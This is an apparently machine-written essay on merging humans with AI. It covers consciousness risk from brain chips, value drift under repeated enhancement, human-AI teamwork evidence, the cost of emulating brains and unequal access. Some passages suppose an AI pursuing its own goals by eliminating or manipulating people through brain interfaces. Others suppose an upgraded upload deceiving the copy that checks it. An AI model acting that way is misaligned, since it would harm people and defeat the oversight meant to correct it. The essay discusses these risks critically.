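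Visual implants provide slightly more evidence. When a current in the visual cortex makes a blind person see a spot of light, an artificial signal has caused an experience. But the living cortex may still be producing the whole experience, with the implant only supplying the input, as light from a screen does for a sighted person.

In an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider mentioned an artificial hippocampus from Ted Berger's laboratory, meant for people who can't form new memories. It comes closer to replacing part of the brain. But people who can't form new memories are still conscious, so its success would not show that a chip can support experience. To show that, researchers would need a chip that replaced a region some experience depends on, and even then they would face the difficulties of the chip test. A patient who could read a chart through such a chip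 but reported seeing nothing would provide more information than any number of patients who were satisfied with theirs.

### The size of the gamble

A healthy thirty-year-old who expects to live another fifty years might be offered a component that would make those years better but has a probability *p* of ending her experience on the day of the operation. If it did, her employer might still benefit from her new abilities, but she would not. On average she would lose 50 × *p* years of conscious life, so the component would have to improve the years she keeps by a fraction greater than *p*/(1 − *p*) to make up for the loss.

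| Chance of ending experience | Average loss of conscious life | Improvement needed in the remaining years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 days | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 6 months | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 5 years | 11% |
| 1 in 2 | 25 years | 100% |

A one-percent risk looks quite acceptable on these figures, since many people might give up six months for a much better memory. But she can't determine the risk from earlier patients' reports of success, so she has to rely on how likely she thinks each theory of consciousness is. If she gives integrated information theory a one-in-ten chance of being right, she should put the risk of replacing her whole brain with ordinary digital chips at one in ten at least. Replacing one small region with a chip would probably put less of her experience at risk.

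Someone who is dying has less to lose. Schneider told Horgan that if she had a brain tumor and a month to live, she might make "a leap of faith" and get some chips.

If all eight billion people had the operation, each at a 1% risk, and the risks were independent, about 80 million would lose their experience. But, as with uploading, the chips would presumably work for everyone or for no one, so there would be a 99% chance that nobody lost their experience and a 1% chance that everybody did. The expected number of victims is 80 million either way, so someone who only adds up expected benefits would accept the same odds for humanity as for one person.

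There are good reasons to be more careful than that. If 80 million people lost conscious experience, billions of others would still be conscious and could have conscious children, but if everyone lost it, there might never be another conscious human. Probably no one would correct the mistake either, because scientists would cite their own reports of being conscious as evidence that the chips worked.

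Humanity can limit this danger by not making the change all at once. If half of all people kept their biological brains, the worst outcome would still leave four billion conscious people, though that half would miss the benefits if the chips turned out to preserve consciousness. An individual can also reduce her risk by choosing components that work alongside living tissue and can be switched off, so that she could go back to the tissue if researchers later decided that the chips were incapable of experience.

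Kurzweil's virtual neurons in the cloud would be additions of this kind, leaving the original brain in place along with any experience it has. But that brain would become a tiny part of the enlarged mind, so if computers can't be conscious, nearly all of that mind would work without experiencing anything. Schneider suggests that consciousness would then be a "design ceiling" on enhancement. People who wanted to experience their own thinking would have to think with biological neurons, while AI would face no such limit.

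## When enhancement becomes the replacement of humans

A person could survive a long series of enhancements and still lose most of what she lived for. Suppose Marta, who is forty, gets a better memory, then faster reasoning, then dozens of other upgrades. Every operation succeeds, and after each one she is still conscious and still Marta. By the hundredth, she might nevertheless have lost interest in her husband, her work and everything else she cared about at forty.

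According to the accumulation premise, if each step keeps what matters, the whole series does too. This follows logically if each step keeps everything that matters, but real upgrades would more likely keep nearly all of it, and small losses add up. Identity is different because if Marta is the same person after each upgrade as she was before it, she is the same person at the end, however little she resembles her old self.

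### Three meanings of "human"

"Human" can mean a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, the main critic of radical enhancement discussed here, treats a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. He thinks radical enhancement would probably create a new species. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts this because the barriers to interbreeding that Agar describes are mostly psychological, and people who had stopped aging might still have children with people who hadn't.

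The word can also refer to a range of abilities and experiences, such as living for about eighty years and forgetting most of what happens in them. Agar uses this range to distinguish radical enhancement from moderate enhancement, which takes people only to levels within or close to what humans can already reach. Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) similarly defines a posthuman as a being whose health, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology.

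Finally, "human" can refer to what people value and whom they love. A woman who stayed healthy for five hundred years would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition, but she could still belong to *Homo sapiens* and love the same people. The reverse happens in the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, which Agar uses as an illustration, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Aliens take over people in their sleep. The victims keep their memories but lose the ability to love, and they then recommend the change to everyone else. Still being able to breed with other humans would do little to make up for that loss.

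Francis Fukuyama gives human nature more weight, arguing in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that human rights rest on a nature all people share, so altering it could undermine their equality. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) lists him among the "bioconservatives", who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature. The usual objection is that human nature includes cruelty as well as kindness. Allen Buchanan, quoted by Blackford, points out that people can tell the good parts from the bad, so they must be using a standard that is partly independent of human nature. Fukuyama may still be right about the danger to equality, but that would be a reason to worry about how enhanced people treat others. It would not show that Marta's own life had become worse.

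### One percent at a time

Suppose each upgrade preserves 99% of the original values and ties Marta still has. After two upgrades, she has 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of the originals. After 69 she has just under half, and after 100 about 37%.

| Kept at each upgrade | After 10 upgrades | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

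Nobody knows which row is realistic, and they differ enormously. The calculation also treats values as separate and equally important, and it counts only losses. Real losses might come in clusters. If an upgrade made Marta impatient with slow talkers, she could lose most of her friends at once. Or the losses might overlap. If one upgrade after another changed only her taste in music, the total would level off. She would probably gain new values too, and might end up caring about as many things as ever, with nearly two-thirds of them new.

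Marta could try to protect some of her values from change. If 30% of them were protected and the rest eroded as before, she would keep 56% after a hundred upgrades and could never fall below 30%. But protecting her love for her children may not protect her relationship with them. If she thought a thousand times faster than they did, she might still love them but find an evening with them almost unbearable.

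It also matters whether Marta wants the changes. If she welcomed nine-tenths of them, she would still have lost 63% of her original values, but only about 6% against her will. People who outgrow a prejudice don't usually count it as a loss. But Marta would judge the sixtieth upgrade with values that the first fifty-nine had altered. *AI Will Not Replace Us. We Will Replace Ourselves* suggests that an AI built into someone's mind might eventually help decide "which goals are worth pursuing", until nobody could separate that person's judgment from the system's. Marta's approval would then be poor evidence that the change was good for her.

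A stricter test would be whether Marta at forty would accept the whole series of changes if she could see it in advance. She might refuse, even though she would have agreed to each step when it came. But this test may be too strict, since many six-year-olds would refuse to become forty-year-olds.

### Growing up, and a thousand years of history

Most of what adults cared about at six no longer matters to them, and few of them mind. Bostrom argues that if a standard for remaining the same person is strict enough to rule out becoming posthuman, it also rules out growing up, which nobody thinks is bad for a child. He adds that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would consider it a misfortune when someone failed to.

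Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, replies that most children want to grow up, and that adults' rational capacities give their judgment authority over the child's. That is why parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army. Agar says that an adult who does not expect to become posthuman can reject the authority of a posthuman self who would look down on the adult's marriage or love of Jane Austen.

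The appeal to rational capacities could easily backfire, because a posthuman could claim the same advantage over Agar that he claims over a child. A better reason for treating the two cases differently is that an adult has more to lose. Few people depend on a six-year-old's commitments, and growing up makes her more like the adults who love her. Marta would become less like the people she loves, unless they upgraded at about the same pace.

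Cultures also change a great deal. If each generation passed on 97% of its values, about 37% would remain after thirty-three generations, or roughly a thousand years. A villager from the year 1026 would probably be horrified by how few people in modern Europe go to church, and might say that everything important had been lost. Blackford observes that our ancestors might have prevented changes we are now glad of, such as the weakening of sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war, if they had foreseen them.

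This is a good reason not to treat today's values as final. But people tend to approve of whatever values they end up with, as the victims in the film do, so our approval doesn't prove much. Cultural change has also had limits. Blackford notes that typical human abilities and evolved emotions, such as love for one's children, restrict the values a society can have. The villager would recognize a modern parent's grief. Radical enhancement could change the emotions that make this recognition possible.

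### Agar's case for stopping early

Agar favors moderate enhancement and rejects radical enhancement. He starts from the claim that value can be relative to a species, so an experience worth having for a human might be worth nothing to another kind of being. Much of what people value most also depends on human abilities. They like Austen, for example, because of what she tells them about human beings.

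Chess is another of his examples. The computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, could evaluate 200 million positions a second. Someone with that ability on a chip in their brain could compete with Deep Blue, but would miss out on Kasparov's experience of developing his talent over many years.

Agar then argues that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people judge their lives. Marta's earlier achievements and relationships would come to seem trivial to her, and she would have little reason to remember them. He concludes that she should refuse, since she has to decide with the values she has now. He says there is nothing "objectively inferior" about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but that his own values make it wrong for him to become either.

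He gives the same answer to people who would spread the change over many small steps. Dementia is less frightening when it comes on slowly, but people still have reason to prevent it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks going slowly makes a change harmless. It does not show that enhancement is harmful, though, because dementia takes abilities away without adding any.

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds much of this speculative, and suggests that descendants so brilliant that our hardest problems bored them would presumably find harder ones. That seems right about chess and mathematics, but less so about people. Marta could easily replace a dull hobby, but at forty she does not want to replace her husband with someone more interesting. Most people likewise wouldn't exchange their children for more gifted ones. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, calls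 this general attitude evaluative conservatism, a preference for the values in our present way of life even when enhancement promises significant goods.

Agar allows for emergencies. Jumping from a moving car makes sense if it is heading for a cliff, and he would accept posthuman children if nothing else could prevent an apocalypse. Altman made an argument of this kind in 2017 when he defended merging as a way to avoid conflict with superhuman AI. Agar's case therefore doesn't refute Altman's, but it implies that even a successful merger could involve great losses.

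### Bostrom's answer

Hughes and Bostrom (2007), in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, each published a letter answering an earlier article by Agar. Bostrom agreed that humans need not adopt a posthuman's values any more than a dog's, but he argued that people already have some values that only a posthuman could fully realize.

Bostrom's clearest example is health. Marta doesn't want to get cancer next year, and she probably won't want it at eighty or a hundred and fifty either. He estimates that if lethal diseases disappeared and other causes of death stayed the same, people would live about a thousand years on average, so her ordinary wish to stay healthy would lead to a posthuman life.

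Other values might be harder to recognize in advance. Bostrom borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you, roughly, if you would want to want it once you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, posthuman life could contain things that are already values for Marta even though she can't yet imagine them.

The argument is convincing about health, because Marta could still love the same people at 150. It is less convincing about intelligence, as Bostrom's own illustration shows. He asks the reader to imagine gradually becoming posthuman. Early on, while your abilities are still within the normal human range, you stop spending weekends in the pub with your "old buddies" and find new friends who can discuss more significant things. By your 170th birthday, you speak a language that expresses thoughts no unenhanced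 human could have. Each stage may well be better for you, but the illustration leaves out what your old friends think of the change.

Bostrom lists conditions that would make it most plausible that a person's identity had survived enhancement. New abilities would add to old ones, which the person could still use from time to time. The changes would be gradual, and she would freely and competently choose each step. She would keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and the changes would fit her life story. These conditions come close to holding a core fixed. They would also limit how far Marta could enhance herself alone, since most relationships depend on the other person being able to keep up.

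Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) shares Agar's doubt that posthumans would still enjoy human pleasures, pointing out that few humans take great joy in picking lice out of one another's hair, as chimpanzees do. Bostrom thinks that someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in a folk song. No doubt they can, but humans, unlike folk songs, might notice if posthumans found them boring.

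Bostrom also accepts that becoming posthuman could be bad for a man whose deepest commitment is to his wife, if one of her central wishes is that he stay human. He calls this a special case, but it might be common.

### Choosing values one does not yet have

The philosopher L. A. Paul has raised a different problem, whether Marta could make such a decision rationally at all. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes someone's core preferences and teaches them what the experience is like, which they could learn only by having it. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains, standard decision theory has people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. Marta doesn't know what being posthuman is like, so she can't say how much she would value it. She also has to decide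 whether to use her current preferences or the ones she would have afterward.

Some philosophers think other people's reports can solve the first problem. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what it is like. It seems rational to look. Upgraded people could recommend upgrading in the same way. But an upgrade may change what a person enjoys, and the victims in *Body Snatchers* would also recommend what happened to them.

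Richard Pettigrew proposes a solution to the second problem. Marta would gather evidence about how people's preferences change, then give some weight to the preferences of her past, present and future selves, much as a group combines its members' wishes. Paul objects that this treats Marta's future self as a third party. Enhancement complicates the proposal further, because a device that could adjust Marta's preferences could make her future self delighted with almost anything. Counting that delight in favor of the operation would justify nearly any operation.

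People do choose new values in ordinary life. Blackford draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who calls this aspiration. A student who wants to become a doctor doesn't yet have a doctor's outlook, but she has met doctors and has some idea of what she is aiming for. But the first radically enhanced people would have no one to learn from. Blackford compares them to a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself", but with much more at risk, and he recommends starting with moderate enhancements and reassessing along the way.

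This seems the most sensible approach, although the people reviewing the results would already have changed. Marta can rationally choose values she doesn't yet have if she has seen how people live with them and can still turn back. She would have neither safeguard if she became a posthuman mind in a single step.

### The same being by two routes

Suppose Marta has had all hundred upgrades, and a company builds a being exactly like her from scratch, with the same memory of her wedding. If the upgraded Marta is humanity transformed and the other being is a machine that replaces humanity, that can only be because of where they came from.

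Perhaps that makes no difference, and the built being would be just as good a successor as the upgraded Marta. A world of such beings would then be as good as a world of upgraded humans. Moravec could accept this, since he thought of robots as humanity's children. But then nobody would need to merge, because anyone who wanted good successors could build them directly, and living people would lose the comfort of expecting to be among them.

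But origin may matter. Bostrom observes that health is valuable however someone gets it, but an Olympic medal is worth much less if the winner cheated. Being Marta is more like the medal, because it depends on a particular history. The upgraded Marta made the promises she remembers, so her husband can hold her to them, while the built being remembers a wedding it never attended. At forty, Marta can expect to become the upgraded Marta, but not the built being.

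This second answer is the better one for Marta and her family, and it supports merging with AI over building separate AI. It does not show that the world would be better with the upgraded Marta in it, since the two beings have equally good lives. It also gives Marta less reason to upgrade as the losses add up. If she no longer cares about her husband or her promises, she will be a stranger to him even though they are still married.

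A supporter of merger can't rely on both answers at once. If the only reason to become posthuman is how wonderful posthumans would be, that is just as good a reason to build them. A supporter who argues that people would live on has to show that they would keep enough of what they care about, and 37% may not be enough.

### Embryos and generations

Biological enhancement could avoid changing any adult's values by starting with embryos. In embryo selection, a couple creates several embryos through in vitro fertilization, a laboratory tests their DNA, and the couple chooses the one with the highest predicted intelligence. If they have ten embryos and the predictions vary with a standard deviation of 3 IQ points, the best will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the child would gain between 4 and 5 points if the predictions were accurate.

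That is a moderate enhancement at most. Even if every later generation made the same gain and chose partners from families that had done the same, a rise of 100 points would take more than twenty generations, or over six hundred years. Researchers might shorten this by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combining them, and repeating the selection several times in the laboratory before anyone became pregnant. They would first have to make such eggs and sperm work safely in humans.

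Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it isn't limited to the variants the parents carry. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, targeting a single gene to try to make them resistant to HIV. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so a large increase would require many edits, each with some risk of unintended damage. Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a new generation, but the edits would have to reach many cells in a brain that has already developed.

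Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, sees an advantage in the slowness of generational change. Each generation would receive only moderate enhancements, some before birth or in early childhood, which would become the new normal. After enough generations, people would be radically enhanced by our standards, though nobody would have changed radically. Brennan takes each person's starting point to be age two, when they have few settled values to lose and will probably remember nothing of their life so far.

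This protects individuals, but Brennan accepts that humanity as a whole would lose something. Our descendants might take no more interest in our art and ideas than we take in those of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human relative. Brennan thinks the improvement could justify this loss, and that each generation could stop if things went badly. But later generations would make that judgment with minds that earlier ones had altered, so they might not notice what they had lost.

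Parents might feel the loss sooner. Agar thinks it is reasonable for people not to want children who would find them "contemptibly primitive". He does not think the children would be worse off, because they would never have had human values to give up.

Embryo selection is also very slow compared with the forecast pace of AI. A child from an embryo chosen in January 2027 would be born that autumn and turn eighteen in 2045, the year Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI. The child would still be at school in 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation.

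## Whether merged humans could keep up with separately built AI

Even if everyone who merged with AI stayed conscious and remained themselves, they would not inherit the world if AIs with no human part outcompeted them. Altman and Musk make the stronger claim that merging would protect people from AI.

### One team instead of two species

Altman's case in 2017 was that humans and superhuman AI would fight for dominance as two species, but not as one team.

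Musk has a similar fear. He told Axios that *Homo sapiens* pushed other primates into small corners of the world after becoming much smarter than them, and that the same could happen to us. According to Inverse, he thinks Neuralink has to link brains to computers before digital superintelligence arrives, or soon after. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk, testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis".

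Even if a billion people merged with a billion AIs, any company could still train another AI and link it to nobody. That AI would be as much a rival to the merged humans as it would have been to ordinary ones. A government could try to require that every powerful AI be linked to a person, but a government strong enough to enforce that could probably also ban dangerous AIs, and then nobody would need to merge for protection. Merged humans might also fight each other, as humans already do despite belonging to one species.

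The AI that someone links to also has to be safe already. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav argues that an AI with its own goals would have a reason to get rid of any human who could interfere with them. A device that writes to the brain would make this easier, because people have long practice at resisting manipulation through speech but none at resisting it inside their neurons. If the AI is safe, most of the danger is gone before anyone merges with it. Niplav thinks Musk's comparison with the cortex and the limbic system doesn't help, because the limbic system is not a cleverer system pursuing different goals.

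Strad hopes that making an AI part of us would tie its aims to ours more firmly than programming could. That might work if the AI learned what a person wanted from her brain signals. But the AI could also gradually change what she wanted, and then their aims would agree perfectly because hers had changed.

A good interface could still help with safety. Someone who could follow an AI's reasoning as it happened might notice it hiding something, and people could do the long-term planning while AI handled only short-term steps. niplav doubts this mainly because a person at a keyboard can already do most of it, though more slowly. If an implant made a supervisor twice as effective, an AI that became twice as capable would cancel the gain. Implants would also speed up the people building more powerful AI, unless only safety researchers had them.

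### What the human part adds

Hyperdimensional's essay suggests that people could contribute tacit knowledge, which they use but can't write down. It calls augmenting our brains "likely the only way" to keep up with what AI will bring, but says nobody knows whether augmentation would be enough.

Chess provides the longest record of people and machines working together. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, apparently because the amateurs were better at working with the machines. At a similar event in 2014, human-computer teams won 53 games and computers playing alone won 42, by Kevin Kelly's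 count in Wired. Chess programs have since become so strong that people seldom improve on their moves. In top correspondence chess, where players may use these programs and take days over a move, nearly every game is now a draw.

People remained useful in chess for at least seventeen years after a machine beat the world champion, but not indefinitely. The period could be longer in work that is less clearly defined than chess, or shorter if AI improves faster than chess programs did.

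The best-known study of other kinds of work is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* explains that the result depended on which was stronger. The team did 0.46 better than people alone when the people were stronger, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

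Those experiments mostly used older systems that sort things into categories. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), used AI agents to gather results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but did worse than the better partner working alone by 0.35. Teams that divided the work did better than others. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

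*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways people hold back a stronger AI. They reject correct answers they don't understand, accept wrong ones from a system that seems authoritative, and stop paying attention after a long run of good answers.

A person improves an AI's answers if she fixes more of them than she spoils. Suppose she fixes a third of its mistakes and spoils one in twenty of its correct answers. If the AI is right 70% of the time, then out of every 100 answers she fixes 10 and spoils 3.5 on average. If it is right 99% of the time, she fixes about 0.3 and spoils about 5. Even if her skill stays the same, she stops being useful once the AI is right about 87% of the time.

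The most encouraging recent evidence is Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which analyzed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. Skill at working with the AI was partly separate from skill at the questions, and it was higher in people who were better at inferring what information the AI had. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model that got 29% of the questions wrong, which left people many errors to correct.

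### How much steering AI development still needs

AI companies have a strong incentive to stop using people who add nothing, so their own research is a good place to check whether people still contribute. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* reports that Anthropic disclosed that figure in an October 2026 securities filing and said its engineers increasingly direct and review the work. A month earlier, Anthropic had estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models.

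Google DeepMind reported a larger role for people. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, which covers the figures behind Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

Tests also show gaps in what AI can do alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, and that OpenAI considers humans "still central". In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement.

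People are clearly still contributing without implants. But Anthropic's figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recent gains to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) also reports that agents already control part of the computing power used for this work. According to 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would not give up human supervision entirely, because it wants to keep AI from getting out of control. That is a reason to keep people involved even if they slow the work down.

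How much humans would slow a human-AI team depends on their share of the work. A project might take such a team 100 days, including 10 for the human's part. If the AI became a hundred times faster, the team would finish in about 11 days, but an AI that could also do the human's part at that speed would finish in one. An implant that doubled the person's speed would cut the team's time to about six days. To go faster than that, the person would have to hand over more of the decisions, and would eventually just be watching the AI work.

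Musk said in one interview that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and that human intelligence would eventually be less than 1% of all intelligence. He wanted humans to be "along for the ride", which is a more modest aim than running the world.

### The cost of running an upload

An upload would have no living tissue to slow it down, and its owner could copy it. The LessWrong memo on brain emulation estimates what this would cost.

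A computer emulating a human brain would have to keep the state of about 170 trillion synapses in memory, including the inactive ones. With the details needed for learning, that comes to about 3.5 million gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need about 40,000 of them. If programmers could drop the weakest synapses without doing harm, 10,000 to 20,000 chips might be enough. At $2 an hour for each chip, 20,000 would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

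Speed is limited because all the chips have to finish one update of the brain before starting the next, and each second of brain activity takes 10,000 updates. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each update. The calculations take about 11 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for sending signals between chips. At ten times human speed, the chips would have only 10 microseconds, less than the calculations take.

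| Worker | Cost of one hour of work at human pace |
|---|---|
| Emulation running at human speed | $40,000 |
| Emulation running at five times human speed | $8,000 |
| Skilled professional | $200 |
| Emulation compressed a thousandfold, at human speed | $40 |

AI is far cheaper to run than an emulation. A leading model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation running at human speed would cost $120,000 if it took three hours to do the same. This comparison overstates AI's advantage, because hard tasks require much more computing than a single draft. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, but even that would pay for only about 35 minutes of one emulation.

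These figures assume present-day chips and rental prices, a fairly detailed model of each neuron, and software that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. The least certain part is how long signals would take to travel among thousands of chips. If the price of computing halved every two years, an emulation would cost no more than a skilled professional after 11 to 15 years. But AI runs on similar chips and would get cheaper too, so emulations would be no closer to competing with it.

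Compressing the emulation into a smaller neural network that reproduces what it does could make a bigger difference. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities is about a thousandth of what the detailed simulation uses, which suggests that less computing power could be enough. At $40 an hour, an upload would be cheaper than most professionals. Copying a person's next few seconds of behavior might be fairly easy, but copying how her beliefs and attachments change over years could require running the full emulation for years to produce the training data.

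A compressed copy might also fail to preserve the person. The more money a company saved by ignoring the causes of her behavior, the more the copy would resemble a chatbot trained on her diary. Uploads might then become cheap enough to compete with separately built AI only if they were no longer the people who had uploaded.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson has written the most detailed description of a world where uploads do compete. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes that uploads, which he calls ems, become cheap before any other kind of AI can do most human jobs.

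Suppose an em lawyer costs $5 an hour to run and clients pay $200. Each new copy earns $195 an hour in profit, so she or her owners will keep copying her until competition among the copies lowers the fee to about $5. The same happens in every profession. Ems earn just enough to pay for their hardware, and biological people, who can't live on $5 an hour, stop earning wages.

Hanson expects the economy to double every month or so. Most ems would be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and a typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human. Many would do one task and then end or retire. The era might last one or two calendar years, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

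In this world the heirs would be of human origin. But Hanson's ems are two hundred times faster than the fastest emulation the memo considers feasible with its hardware, and they have no separately built AI rivals. If an AI could do the lawyer's work for $1 an hour, the same competition would bring her fee down to $1, and she could no longer pay for the computer she ran on. Most forecasts put human-level AI before emulation, so uploads would probably face such rivals from the start.

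Competition could also change the uploads themselves. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worries that uploads might replace parts of their minds with more efficient modules, each time for sound business reasons, until nobody was conscious. That could leave a rich and busy civilization with nobody to enjoy it. He also worries that minds which spent time on play, art or friendship might lose out to minds that only worked.

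Hanson is less worried, because he thinks human minds are too tangled for anyone to redesign easily, so ems would still fall in love and make friends. This is plausible for early ems, but their humanity would then depend on engineers not knowing how to remove it. An upload that could not change would also have more trouble keeping up with adaptable AIs.

### Staying in charge without keeping up

People might not need to match AI if they owned it. Hanson expects biological humans to live on their investments. If someone's shares grew as fast as an economy that doubled every month, she would be about 4,000 times richer after a year without working. Retired people already keep their houses and pensions, even though younger, stronger workers could take them.

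But retired people can vote, and workers expect to grow old. Neither is a reason for an AI to respect human property. Its designers would have to make it obey the law, which is the safety problem Altman hoped merging would solve. If they succeeded, ownership would protect people whether or not they had merged.

A coordinated halt to AI development would remove the competition. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement in which leaders of the main Western AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement does not commit the companies to slowing down. If governments stopped AI short of superhuman ability and kept it there, merged humans would have time to catch up, though any country that broke the agreement would gain a large advantage.

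### An upload as a safer start

Some people would use such a halt to build superhuman intelligence from an upload. An emulation of a kind and sensible person would have human values from the start, so nobody would have to work out how to program those in. Researchers could then increase its intelligence in small steps. niplav adds that if emulations ran faster than people, they could spend the extra time finding ways to make AI safe.

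The memo's figures suggest that help would be expensive. Running emulations on 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 would support about 50 of them. At five times human speed, they would do the work of 250 researchers for $2 million an hour, while hiring 250 human researchers would cost about $50,000 an hour.

The memo also doubts that an upload would be a safer starting point. An emulation with slight errors might be "effectively drunk or insane", and making it much more intelligent would change it far more than those errors would. Engineers can train, test and inspect an artificial system they designed, but nobody designed the brain. This is a fair warning about early emulations, but it may give engineers too much credit, since they don't fully understand their AI systems either.

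Supporters could answer that uploads offer an unusual safeguard, because researchers could upgrade one copy and ask an unchanged copy whether the upgraded one still seemed like itself. That might work for the first few upgrades, but later the unchanged copy would be judging a much cleverer mind, which might know exactly how to reassure it. Also, a person chosen for being kind and sensible in ordinary life would not have shown how they would behave with thousands of copies of themselves and more power than any government.

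## Unequal access and the position of unenhanced people

Merged humans could keep up with AI and run the world even if most people never merged. In the case of the thousand uploads, a pandemic killed everyone else, but more ordinary causes could keep billions of people from merging.

### Who would miss out

Some people would be unable to pay. Torres expects nearly everyone to be excluded, writing that the "digital afterlife is not for the 99.9 percent" because the tech billionaires will never let the masses join them. That is a guess about billionaires' motives, and companies usually make more money by selling to more people. But cost could exclude people even if nobody intended it. If running each emulation cost $350 million a year, as the LessWrong memo estimates, running emulations of just the other 0.1 percent, about eight million people, would cost more than twenty times the world's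 annual economic output.

Other people would refuse even if the price fell. They might have religious objections, fear surgery, think an upload would be someone else, or like their lives as they are.

Some people could not merge with AI even if they could afford it. A cochlear implant lets deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve, so it can't help someone born without that nerve. Brain surgery would be too dangerous for some patients, and advanced dementia might leave too little of a person's memory for an emulation to preserve. Selecting or editing embryos can't enhance anyone who has already been born.

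The largest group without access may be the people who die before the technology arrives. More than 60 million people die every year, so over a billion will die before 2045, Kurzweil's date for merging, and over two billion before 2064, Sandberg's median date for emulation. Kurzweil reportedly takes 80 pills a day, according to TIME's *Ray Kurzweil*, in the hope of reaching "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to life expectancy for every year that passes.

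Merger would not harm people who die before it exists, but they would gain the most if it were developed sooner. A year's delay could deprive 60 million people of the chance to merge, while giving everyone else another year for prices to fall and for surgeons to make the operation safer.

### Phones, vaccines and cochlear implants

Kurzweil thinks unequal access will solve itself. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes a 2024 interview in which he pointed out that phones had become cheap and said that "this issue goes away over time". Many vaccines have also become cheap. In his latest book, Kurzweil dismisses the idea that wealthy elites would hoard the new abundance. Honigmann called him "a master of all sciences except politics" in a review of the book for The Spectator.

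Unlike brain implants, phones and vaccines don't require surgery. They spread partly because people who already had them gained when others got them too. A phone is more useful when more people have one, and a vaccinated person is less likely to infect others.

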